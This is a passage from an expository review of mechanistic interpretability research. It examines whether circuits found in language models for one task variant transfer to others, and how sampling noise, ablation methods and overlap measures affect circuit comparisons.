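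Circuits often transferred between tasks in only one direction. The circuit for repeating a string copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit never repeated one correctly. This makes sense if repeating includes copying, and it means that a circuit's specificity depends on which other task is used to test it. Overlap between circuits again predicted function poorly. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its first symbol to the end had some of the highest overlaps (0.36 to 0.42) but mostly failed on each other's tasks.

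The researchers then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. The results for one pair were:

| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both combined | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combination could echo, which neither circuit could do alone. It also lost almost all its ability to reverse, even though it contained the whole reverse circuit. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards a state from which the model can perform another of its operations. The full model could already echo perfectly, so the combination recovered an existing skill. The parts seem reusable to some extent, but combining two circuits does not simply combine their abilities. A model trained only on ten related operations is also likely to share more parts between tasks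 than a general language model.

### What a finer unit can recover

The size of the unit affects how much overlap researchers find between the circuits for different tasks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use entirely different neurons in the same block, and a list of blocks will count this as overlap. Connections also give more detail than blocks, because two tasks can use the same block but send its output to different places. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* used connections and found clear differences between tasks. The circuits for sums written in digits and in words were similar, but the circuit for calculating an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 differed from the circuit for spelling out the same expression.

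This is consistent with the finding that components are shared. In the task-mixing experiment, Rai and colleagues kept only one task's connections and found that the model usually failed at the other task, whereas Li and Subramani removed one task's components and found that the model failed at everything. Both results are possible if each task needs a large set of shared components and a smaller set of its own.

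The most important neurons also differ between tasks in much larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain. The sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same group and 3.0% for tasks in different groups. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its group and 2.5% on tasks outside it.

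These neurons are specific to a broader kind of task than the one used to find them. The formal-reasoning group contains arithmetic, logic and computer code, and ablating the neurons found for one of these tasks lowered accuracy on the others by 32.0% on average. A researcher who narrows formal reasoning to two-digit addition may therefore find neurons that also matter for evaluating code.

The drawback of smaller units is the low consistency that Li and Subramani measured. They tested whether features avoid this problem, using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits and just as specific. But average reuse rose only from 9.4% for neurons to 17.3% for features, compared with more than 90% for components.

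The unit of analysis therefore limits what narrowing a task can achieve. A narrower dataset changes which inputs contribute to the scores, but if the units are a model's 26 MLP blocks, most will still be selected. A circuit of neurons or features can be specific, but the units that recur across a narrow dataset may only reflect the format its examples share. On the indirect-object sentences, ablating the 256 features that Gemma 2 2B used on at least half of the examples left its accuracy at 100%, while ablating the features most important to each individual sentence made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

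## Does a circuit found on one subset hold for the rest of the task?

When every example in a dataset has the same format, researchers cannot tell from that dataset alone whether a circuit works for the task in general or only for that format. They can find out by testing whether the circuit transfers, meaning that it stays faithful on examples of the same task in another format. Hanna and colleagues tested transfer between different tasks, such as naming countries and naming categories, while Rai and colleagues tested it between versions of the same task.

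### How the transfer test works

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks from their mixing experiment: 17 of entity binding, seven of indirect object identification, five of addition and three of sequence completion. Each variant keeps the rule that connects the input to the answer. Some change the complexity, for example by listing eight objects and boxes instead of two. Others change the syntax, by rewording a sum or swapping the order of two names. A few change the domain, meaning the kind of word involved, by replacing Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y".

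The researchers compared two variants only if they differed in a single respect, so that they could trace a failure to that change. For variants *i* and *j*, the test runs as follows:

1. Find a circuit for each variant from 600 of its own prompts, using EAP-IG and keeping the top 5% of edges.
2. Measure the faithfulness of both circuits on 200 new prompts of variant *j*.
3. Subtract the score of *i*'s circuit from the score of *j*'s own circuit: Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).
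4. Compare this shortfall with the noise floors of the two variants. If it exceeds the larger one, the transfer from *i* to *j* has failed.
5. Repeat the test from *j* to *i*.

The comparison with *j*'s own circuit matters because some variants are hard to capture with 5% of the edges. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the simplest sequences has a faithfulness of only 0.57 on those sequences. A circuit from slightly harder sequences scores 0.58 on the simplest ones, which is low compared with a perfect score of 1 but as good as the variant's own circuit.

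The noise floor, as before, is the difference that the choice of test prompts alone can produce. Its median over the variants is 5.6 percentage points. Suppose that on *j*, *j*'s own circuit scores 0.90 and *i*'s circuit scores 0.83, and that the noise floors are 4 and 6 points. The shortfall is 7 points, more than either noise floor, so the transfer fails. If *i*'s circuit had scored 0.85, the shortfall would have been 5 points and the transfer would have passed.

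This floor does not account for variation from the prompts used to find the circuit. When the researchers split one variant's data in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.58. Faithfulness may also vary with the prompts. In the mixing experiment, Llama's circuit for indirect objects scored 1.06 on its own task. The transfer experiment appears to use the same setup for this task, with both name orders, 600 prompts and 5% of the edges, yet the circuit scored 0.90. That 16-point difference is several times the noise floor for that task and model, which is at most 4.7 points. A shortfall just above the floor is therefore weak evidence that a circuit does worse on another subset.

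### The results for 136 pairs

The researchers ran the test in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, they left out the tasks it did poorly on. The table counts each pair of variants once for every model in which they tested it.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
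| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs because a task with many variants produces far more pairs than a task with few. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

The counts also don't distinguish small failures from large ones. Both one-way results for addition come from shortfalls of about 3 points or less, which count as failures only because the noise floors for addition are low. For most purposes, the addition circuits held, since each kept a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on every variant the researchers tested it on. This was true even from bare sums such as "10 + 50 =" to sums phrased as questions, although the circuits for those two variants had an edge overlap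 of only 0.35.

For sequence completion, a circuit found at any of the three difficulty levels also worked on the other two, in all three models. In the simplest variant, the model is given a repeated list of names and can predict the next name by finding what followed the latest one before. In the harder variants, two different names have followed the latest one, so the model has to match a longer stretch of the list. These results show that changing the surface of a task does not always change the circuit. However, the variants differ only in how much of the list has to match, and the researchers did not try other kinds of item or other layouts, so the results cover a small range of inputs.

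In all three models, circuits failed to transfer in either direction between sentences with names and sentences that used "Person X" and "Person Y" instead. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter sentences, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. On the name sentences, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit scored 0.73. Ablating edges directly, instead of estimating their effects from gradients, gave the same pattern with larger gaps (0.62 against 0.90, and 0.65 against 0.94). Chinchilla's letter heads had likewise stopped helping when numbers replaced the letters. However, replacing the names changes more than vocabulary, because the new sentences contain the word "Person" four times and the known circuit for this task works by detecting repeated words.

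Of the other four pairs that failed in both directions, one is in Llama and compares sentences about three people with sentences that contain an extra clause. In one direction, it fell short by only 6.4 points, against a noise floor of 4.7. The remaining three pairs all come from entity binding and involve questions about the last object in a list.

### Asking about the first object and the eighth

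In this part of the experiment, each prompt lists eight objects and their boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and so on) and ends with a question about what one box contains. The researchers made eight variants that differ only in where the object and box in question appear in the list. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits in Qwen for each position.

| Position asked about | Circuit from position 1 | Circuit from position 8 | That position's own circuit |
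|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The circuit from position 1 scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where position 8's own circuit scores 0.93. This shortfall of 0.66 is far above any noise floor for this task. (Rai and colleagues describe the result in their main text as a fall from 0.93 on position 1, but their full results give 0.80 there.) The circuit from position 8 scores 1.22 on questions about the first object, above the 0.80 for position 1's own circuit, so the pair counts as transferring only from position 8 to position 1.

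Circuits for adjacent positions have the most edges in common, with overlaps between 0.60 and 0.76. The overlap shrinks steadily with distance in the list, and the circuits for positions 1 and 8 overlap by only 0.41. Rai and colleagues say that transfer weakens steadily too, but in their table the change is more abrupt for the circuit from position 1. Its shortfall is between 5 and 30 points for positions 2 to 7 and then jumps. Questions about the last object seem to be a special case, since the circuits from positions 1 to 6 all score 0.63 or less on them.

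*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a study of how language models retrieve such pairs, offers a possible explanation. Earlier researchers had mostly credited a single positional mechanism, in which the model works out that box E belongs to the first pair and then retrieves that pair's object. The paper proposes two others. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the label E itself to find the pair containing it. In the reflexive mechanism, the model follows a pointer directly to the word "fan". If researchers copy this pointer into a prompt that does not mention a fan, it has nothing to refer to and retrieval fails, whereas a signal for "first pair" would still retrieve whatever object came first.

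If Qwen relies on these mechanisms to different degrees at different positions, circuits from the first and last positions would rank the edges differently, and a circuit from position 1 could lack edges that the model needs for the last object. Rai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, but they did not determine which mechanisms their own circuits contain. The last pair is also right next to the question, so the model might retrieve it in some other way.

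### What one-way transfer can mean

Most of the 136 pairs transferred in only one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's. For instance, a three-step mechanism would contain everything needed for a two-step version of the same problem, but a two-step mechanism would not contain everything needed for the three-step version. Alternatively, they suggest, the two mechanisms may be distinct but share some parts.

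One-way transfer can also arise if the search works better on one variant than on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA sentences, in which the subject's name comes first, scored 0.85 on passive sentences ("John was given a drink by"), while the circuit found on the passive sentences scored only 0.52. On the BABA sentences, the passive circuit scored 0.72 and the BABA circuit 0.85. The test counts this as one-way transfer, but the BABA circuit was better on both variants. Evidently, the edges with the highest average scores are not always the best set of that size, and when the search finds a poor circuit for a variant, circuits from other variants can easily match it.

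The test also fails a circuit for scoring too low but not for scoring too high. The circuit found in Qwen on lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the circuit found on lists of two scores 1.11. This counts as successful transfer, although a circuit with nearly twice the model's preference for the right answer is not reproducing the model's behavior.

A one-way result therefore shows that a circuit of this size from one variant leaves out something that matters for the other, but not that the model uses two mechanisms. Whether it does depends on the computation rather than the list of edges.

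### The indirect-object circuit on altered sentences

An overshoot was informative in a closer study of the best-known circuit. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attributed to GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published 26-head circuit on such sentences. In one set, a clause about Mary being happy comes before John's gift, so both names occur twice. In another, Mary appears three times and John twice, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should give the wrong answer.

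They generated 200 prompts of each type and compared the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. They measured faithfulness as the ratio of the two averages, without a baseline.

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

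The circuit solved both new types almost perfectly, and more reliably than the model it was meant to explain. The model's preference for the right name dropped by nearly two thirds when Mary appeared three times.

Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the way researchers test a circuit. In the original sentences, John is the only repeated name, so the only path that matters to the repetition-detecting heads starts at the second "John". The published circuit includes that path and omits the paths from other words. During testing, researchers replace everything on the omitted paths with averages, which removes the information that Mary was also repeated. The heads detect only John's repetition, the next group of heads steers attention away from John, and the circuit outputs "Mary".

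In the intact model, some of these heads receive information about both repetitions but nothing that distinguishes the one to act on. One head in layer 8 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". Within the circuit, the same head attends more than twice as much to "John". The ablation therefore supplies a cue that is absent from the intact model. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject. The effect could not have been found using the original sentences.

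The researchers then looked for circuits that do match the model on the new sentences. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" to the original circuit's 110 edges lowered its logit difference to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For sentences with three mentions of Mary, adding 20 edges gave a logit difference of 0.97, or 79% of the model's. The new circuits contain all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, so their edge overlap with it is 92% and 85%.

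Nainani and colleagues expected that a different prompt format might need a different circuit, but they conclude that this one generalises surprisingly well. They built the new circuits by extending the old one, which partly explains why all of its edges were reused. But they also repeated the original search by patching paths on the new sentences, and the same heads again had the largest effects. Although the heads generalise well, the published circuit, with its exact set of connections, does not, because it fails to reproduce the model's difficulty with the new sentences.

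The model's remaining success also depends on the order of the names, which the original account left out. Both the model and the extended circuit did better when Mary's name came before John's in the opening clause. A head in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the researchers think it helps determine which of the two repeated names the model suppresses.

Rai and colleagues tested sentences with the same kind of extra clause ("Mary was talking on the phone") as Nainani and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, their circuits for these and for the plain sentences overlapped by 0.52 to 0.57, compared with the 92% that Nainani and colleagues report. The two figures are not directly comparable, because how much of a circuit stays the same when the prompt changes depends heavily on how researchers look for it. Nainani and colleagues extended a small circuit of heads that earlier researchers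 had assembled by hand, whereas Rai and colleagues ran two separate automated searches that each kept about 1,600 edges, including those of the MLP blocks.

### Templates with almost no edges in common

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about changes of template. They began by trying to rule out instability in the search itself, since EAP-IG can find noticeably different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over its steps between the two prompts by the total change in an edge's activation. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step:

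score = Σₖ (gradient at step *k*) × (change in activation during step *k*).

Suppose that an activation rises by 0.9 in a first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in a second step, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives the edge a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. CEAP gives it 0.9, because almost all of the change happened while the activation affected the output. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits from different random samples of the same data generally overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

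Wu and colleagues then used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples of subject–verb agreement in different templates. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness scores were on average within 0.2 of perfect, and compared every pair of circuits. The examples fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

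*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that this undermines the usual practice of averaging over several templates to find a task's circuit. A task can appear in countless templates, researchers can study only a few, and the next one may activate a different circuit. The paper concludes that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". Its abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls this "impossible".

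The stronger wording goes beyond their evidence. A task can have unlimited templates but a limited number of circuits. Wu and colleagues sorted their agreement examples into two groups, and if every further template belonged to one of them, two circuits would cover the task. To show that no set of circuits is enough, they would have to find that new templates keep producing new circuits, for example by adding templates one at a time and counting the groups. They acknowledge that researchers have no principled way to determine which templates share a circuit.

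Their main comparison also measures overlap, not transfer. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for bare sums and for sums in question form shared only about a third of their edges and still worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. A circuit can therefore work on two templates even when the overlap is low, although almost no overlap makes this less likely. The mixing experiment suggests another way to cover several templates. If a single circuit with 5% of the edges can preserve both addition and entity binding, a circuit found on a mixture of two agreement templates could probably preserve both. It might just be two circuits side by side, though, which would make it harder to explain.

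The transfer results support a weaker version of the claim, because most circuits failed on at least one other variant they were tested on. A circuit found on one template may work on the next, but researchers have to check. For example, Wu and colleagues used one sentence to find a circuit that should make the model favour plural verbs. When they patched that circuit while the model processed another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

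They also tested whether simpler models would avoid the problem, using the sparse models of Python code that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained to have small circuits. These models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates was higher in sparser models, but the overlap between different tasks rose to a similar level. The sparser models may therefore be reusing more of their few remaining connections for everything, rather than merging the circuits for different templates.

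### Stability of edge scores as a sign of generalisation

How much a circuit changes between parts of a task might indicate whether the model has learned a general procedure. Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that a model with a general procedure should use the same circuit throughout the task. A model that learned a separate procedure for each input length would have none for inputs longer than those it had learned to handle.

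His measure keeps the scores of all the edges instead of choosing a cut-off. He divides a task into subtasks, such as sums with different numbers of digits, scores every edge on each subtask, and compares the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. This is 1 if two subtasks rank the edges in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For a given way of dividing the task,

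stability = average of ρ(scores on subtask *s*, scores on subtask *t*),

where *s* and *t* are drawn at random according to how common each subtask is. If researchers consider several ways of dividing the task, the lowest average counts.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, which his graph represents with over 79,000 edges. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. When he grouped subtasks whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, he got roughly five families. In one, both numbers had the same length, and in another their lengths differed by one digit. Sums with a longer first number formed a separate family from sums with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers does not change the answer. The model was also generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%.

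Rai and colleagues used only numbers that are single tokens, so their addition variants could not include the differences in length that separated these families in Gemma's edge scores. The near-perfect transfer between their addition circuits may hold only for short numbers. But Sun did not measure transfer, so a circuit for seven-digit sums might also work for sums of a two-digit and a seven-digit number. For some subtasks, he examined the 200 highest-scoring edges and found that many recurred within a family.

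The number of families also depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks belong to one family, and most of the splitting happens between cut-offs of 0.58 and 0.79. A separate method of mapping the similarities without the cut-off produced similar groups. The correlation also weights the order of thousands of unimportant edges as heavily as the order of the few that matter, so two subtasks could share their main edges and still have a modest correlation.

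Sun's second test shows that low stability is not always a bad sign. Sun had phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluate Boolean expressions with and without parentheses. If "not" is the only operator, parentheses never change the answer, but adding them changed the ranking of the model's edges and its accuracy dropped by 40%. With both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer. The rankings again differed, but accuracy changed less. Sun argues that processing the two forms differently was correct in the second case. Predicting generalisation from stability therefore requires knowing in advance whether two subtasks call for the same procedure.

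Sun measured stability and accuracy on the same subtasks and found them consistent with each other, but he did not use stability to predict accuracy on subtasks he had not tested. The causation could run in either direction. Attribution scores are likely to be noisier where a model often fails, and noisy rankings correlate less with each other even if the underlying circuit is the same.

In a third test, Sun prompted Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write out their reasoning before judging statements about sport, such as whether a footballer could have scored a touchdown. Both accuracy and stability rose. The task had no obvious divisions, so he split the examples into five random groups. He notes that these groups are not real subtasks, because they all come from the same source. The result therefore shows how much the edge scores vary between samples, but not whether the models use one circuit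 for different kinds of question.

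## If two subsets give different circuits, does the model compute differently?

Circuits from different parts of a task can share very few edges, as they did for the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small. One possible explanation is that the model has a separate mechanism for each part. The circuits can also differ because each search used only a limited sample of prompts, or because one mechanism has several equally good descriptions and each search found a different one.

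These explanations predict different results, so researchers can test for them:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Find several circuits on fresh samples of the same subset | They overlap about as little as circuits from different subsets |
| Several descriptions of one mechanism | Run each circuit on the other subset, and search one subset for circuits that do not overlap | Circuits with few shared edges work equally well |
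| Distinct mechanisms | Run each circuit on the other subset, then ablate the parts that only one circuit contains | Transfer fails by more than noise allows, and the ablation harms one subset but not the other |

Two circuits can differ for more than one reason at once. The model might use partly different mechanisms on the two subsets, and the circuits would still contain some edges that the search selected by chance.

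### How much circuits vary between samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the task stays the same. They searched for circuits for indirect objects, verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To estimate sampling noise, they used the bootstrap: they drew prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the search on each of 100 such samples. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generators.

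| Change to the data | Average edge overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 between two subsets would therefore be no lower than the average for resamples of a single dataset. The order of the rows is surprising, because resampling a dataset should change its averages about as much as collecting a new one of the same size, yet resampling gave a much lower overlap. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts even though individual edges fluctuate. But the bootstrap circuits also matched the model less often, and the last row leaves out verb agreement, so the rows may differ in more than the source of the prompts.

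Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers patched every edge of GPT-2 small directly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise, but edges near the cut-off can still appear in one sample's circuit and not another's. Suppose an edge's scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.01. If the cut-off is 0.05, practically every sample will include the edge. If the cut-off is 0.095, about three samples in ten will leave it out. A circuit with many borderline edges can change a lot between samples while its most important edges stay the same. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally and could hide such a stable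 core.

They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since more prompts or better estimates might remove some of the variation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a standard their own average would not meet.

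### Different methods on the same prompts

The choice of method can change a circuit more than the choice of prompts. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined the scores and what they substituted for ablated activations. Both circuits agreed with the model on about 80% of prompts. One had 10 edges and the other 28, and their overlap was 0.086, so they shared only three edges. Overlaps for indirect objects in the same model fell to 0.071, but these are weaker evidence. Those circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none described it well.

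Li and Subramani found similar disagreement between EAP-IG and relevance patching. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits overlapped by an average of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An EAP-IG circuit for addition could therefore have less in common with a relevance-patching circuit for addition than with an EAP-IG circuit for naming an indirect object. One reason is that EAP-IG selects far more MLP blocks. Even on a single example, the two methods' component scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36.

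None of this disagreement can come from a difference in mechanism, because the model and the prompts were the same. Comparing two subsets is informative only if researchers use the same method and settings for both.

The measured overlap between circuits also depends on how researchers count it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to that of a random selection, but the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped much more.

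The July 2026 abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* called the set of selected heads stable, but the current version withdraws much of this claim. Some heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models even when other heads scored just as high. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. High overlap, like low overlap, can therefore be an artefact of the method.

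### Copying sequences of rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits mean different mechanisms by changing the inputs while keeping the rule the same. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The words are unrelated, so the model can succeed only by finding the earlier sequence and copying the word that followed it.

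The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text. They matched word length across the bands and added a control condition that drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They then used the edge-removal search by Conmy and colleagues to find circuits in five models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they searched for a circuit on three independent samples of each condition, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 samples).

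The table compares the circuits' structure with their accuracy. "Same" means that both circuits, or the circuit and the test prompts, come from the same condition.

| Model | Overlap, same | Overlap, different | Accuracy, same | Accuracy, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
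| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an overlap of 0.366, while circuits from the same band had an overlap of 0.385. Almost all of the difference between circuits from different bands was therefore noise, though without the repeated samples it would have looked like strong evidence of specialisation. The small remainder was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency did affect which edges the search selected, but it hardly affected how well the circuits worked. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

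They also looked for a core of edges shared across conditions. In the 1.4B model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition was evidently too strict, because edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the missing performance in every model above 70M. They excluded the 70M model from this estimate because it often failed at the task. Heads known to copy were concentrated in the shared core. Edges found in only one condition were mostly unstable, with 87 to 93% of them appearing in just one of the three samples.

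In a further test, the researchers started with the edges common to all conditions and added edges from one band's circuit. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by an average of 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. The researchers seem to have added all the circuit's remaining edges, not just those unique to the band as the paper describes, because the gain equals the whole gap in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. The result is therefore evidence that the circuits transfer as a whole, but weaker evidence about the edges that only one band selected.

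The original band kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This disappeared when the researchers ablated edges by setting them to zero, which suggests to them that the advantage came from the ablation method. The evidence is weak for the larger models because their accuracy under zero ablation was too low to allow much comparison. When the researchers used average values instead of zeros, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the 1.4B model only 66% of the benefit transferred. A slight real specialisation therefore remains possible.

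### Swapping internal states

The circuits could transfer between bands even if the model represented rare and common words differently. To check, the researchers replaced the residual stream vector at the last position of one prompt with the vector from a prompt in another band. In models of 160M parameters and above, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

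The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. By then the vector may already contain the word the model is about to produce. The experiment therefore shows that the bands share a format for the result, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes that result.

One real difference between the bands was how late the models settled on a prediction. When the researchers converted each layer's vector into a prediction, the models settled on rare words 78 to 90% of the way through their layers and on common words 61 to 72% of the way through. The circuits reproduced this delay, which the researchers could not explain. So the models process rare words somewhat differently, but these tests did not detect a separate circuit for them.

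The researchers repeated the main comparisons on verb agreement. Circuits from different frequency bands again had different edges, but 94 to 99% of the benefit transferred. Both tasks are simple. The search also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so the test would not detect two bands using the same edge at different positions.

### Why testing whole components hides the pattern

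Many circuit studies evaluate components rather than connections. If a head has even one edge in the circuit, they keep every edge that leaves it, including those the search rejected. In the 1.4B model, accuracy was 0.12 when the researchers kept only the edges common to all five conditions. It rose by 0.85 when they kept every edge leaving the same components.

Testing whole components can't show which connections a circuit needs. Suppose that two searches select the same head, but one keeps its connection to layer 8 and the other its connection to layer 10. A test of whole components restores both connections in both circuits, so the circuits will perform alike. This could be because either connection is enough, or because the test supplied the missing one. If researchers keep only the connections each search selected and both circuits still work, they know that either connection is enough.

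Component-level tests can make an incomplete circuit look complete, and they don't show how many different sets of edges can support the same behaviour. If a circuit found on one subset also passes these tests on another, that is weak evidence that the model uses the same connections on both.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Bands of words produce different circuits by accident. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for them deliberately on a single task. Their method learns a number *l* for each edge, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search minimises a sum of four penalties:

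loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ꜀ · completeness + λₒ · overlap.

The first penalty is high if the circuit performs the task badly, the second if it has many edges, and the third if the rest of the model can do the task without it. The weights λ set their relative importance. The overlap penalty is new:

overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(*l*ₑ), summed over the edges *e* of an earlier circuit,

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. If two edges are equally useful and the earlier circuit contains one of them, the penalty pushes the search towards the other. The circuits also have to work under zero ablation of all other edges.

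For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, whereas two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks the researchers tried, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11%, and their accuracies were above 90%. Other search methods also gave several circuits for one task, for example when the researchers changed only the order in which the search considered attention heads.

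Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many distinct mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation. Their theoretical argument allows a simpler reading. Each edge contributes to the final decision, and different sets of contributions can add up to the same total. Suppose that five edges raise the right name's lead by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that a lead of 5 is enough. The first edge is a sufficient circuit on its own, as are the second and fifth together and the third and fourth together. These three circuits share no edges, but the full model adds up all five contributions, so the circuits could be parts of one mechanism whose total contribution is larger than the decision requires.

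The completeness test is also evidence against the two circuits being fully independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Yet it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to use it. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

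### Do the circuits share a core?

Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit for indirect objects, only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges alone reached more than 90% accuracy. Each circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges, so there was practically no chance that even one edge would appear in all 20 by luck. These results suggest that the circuits share a common core, although Chen and colleagues interpret the small overlap as the absence of one.

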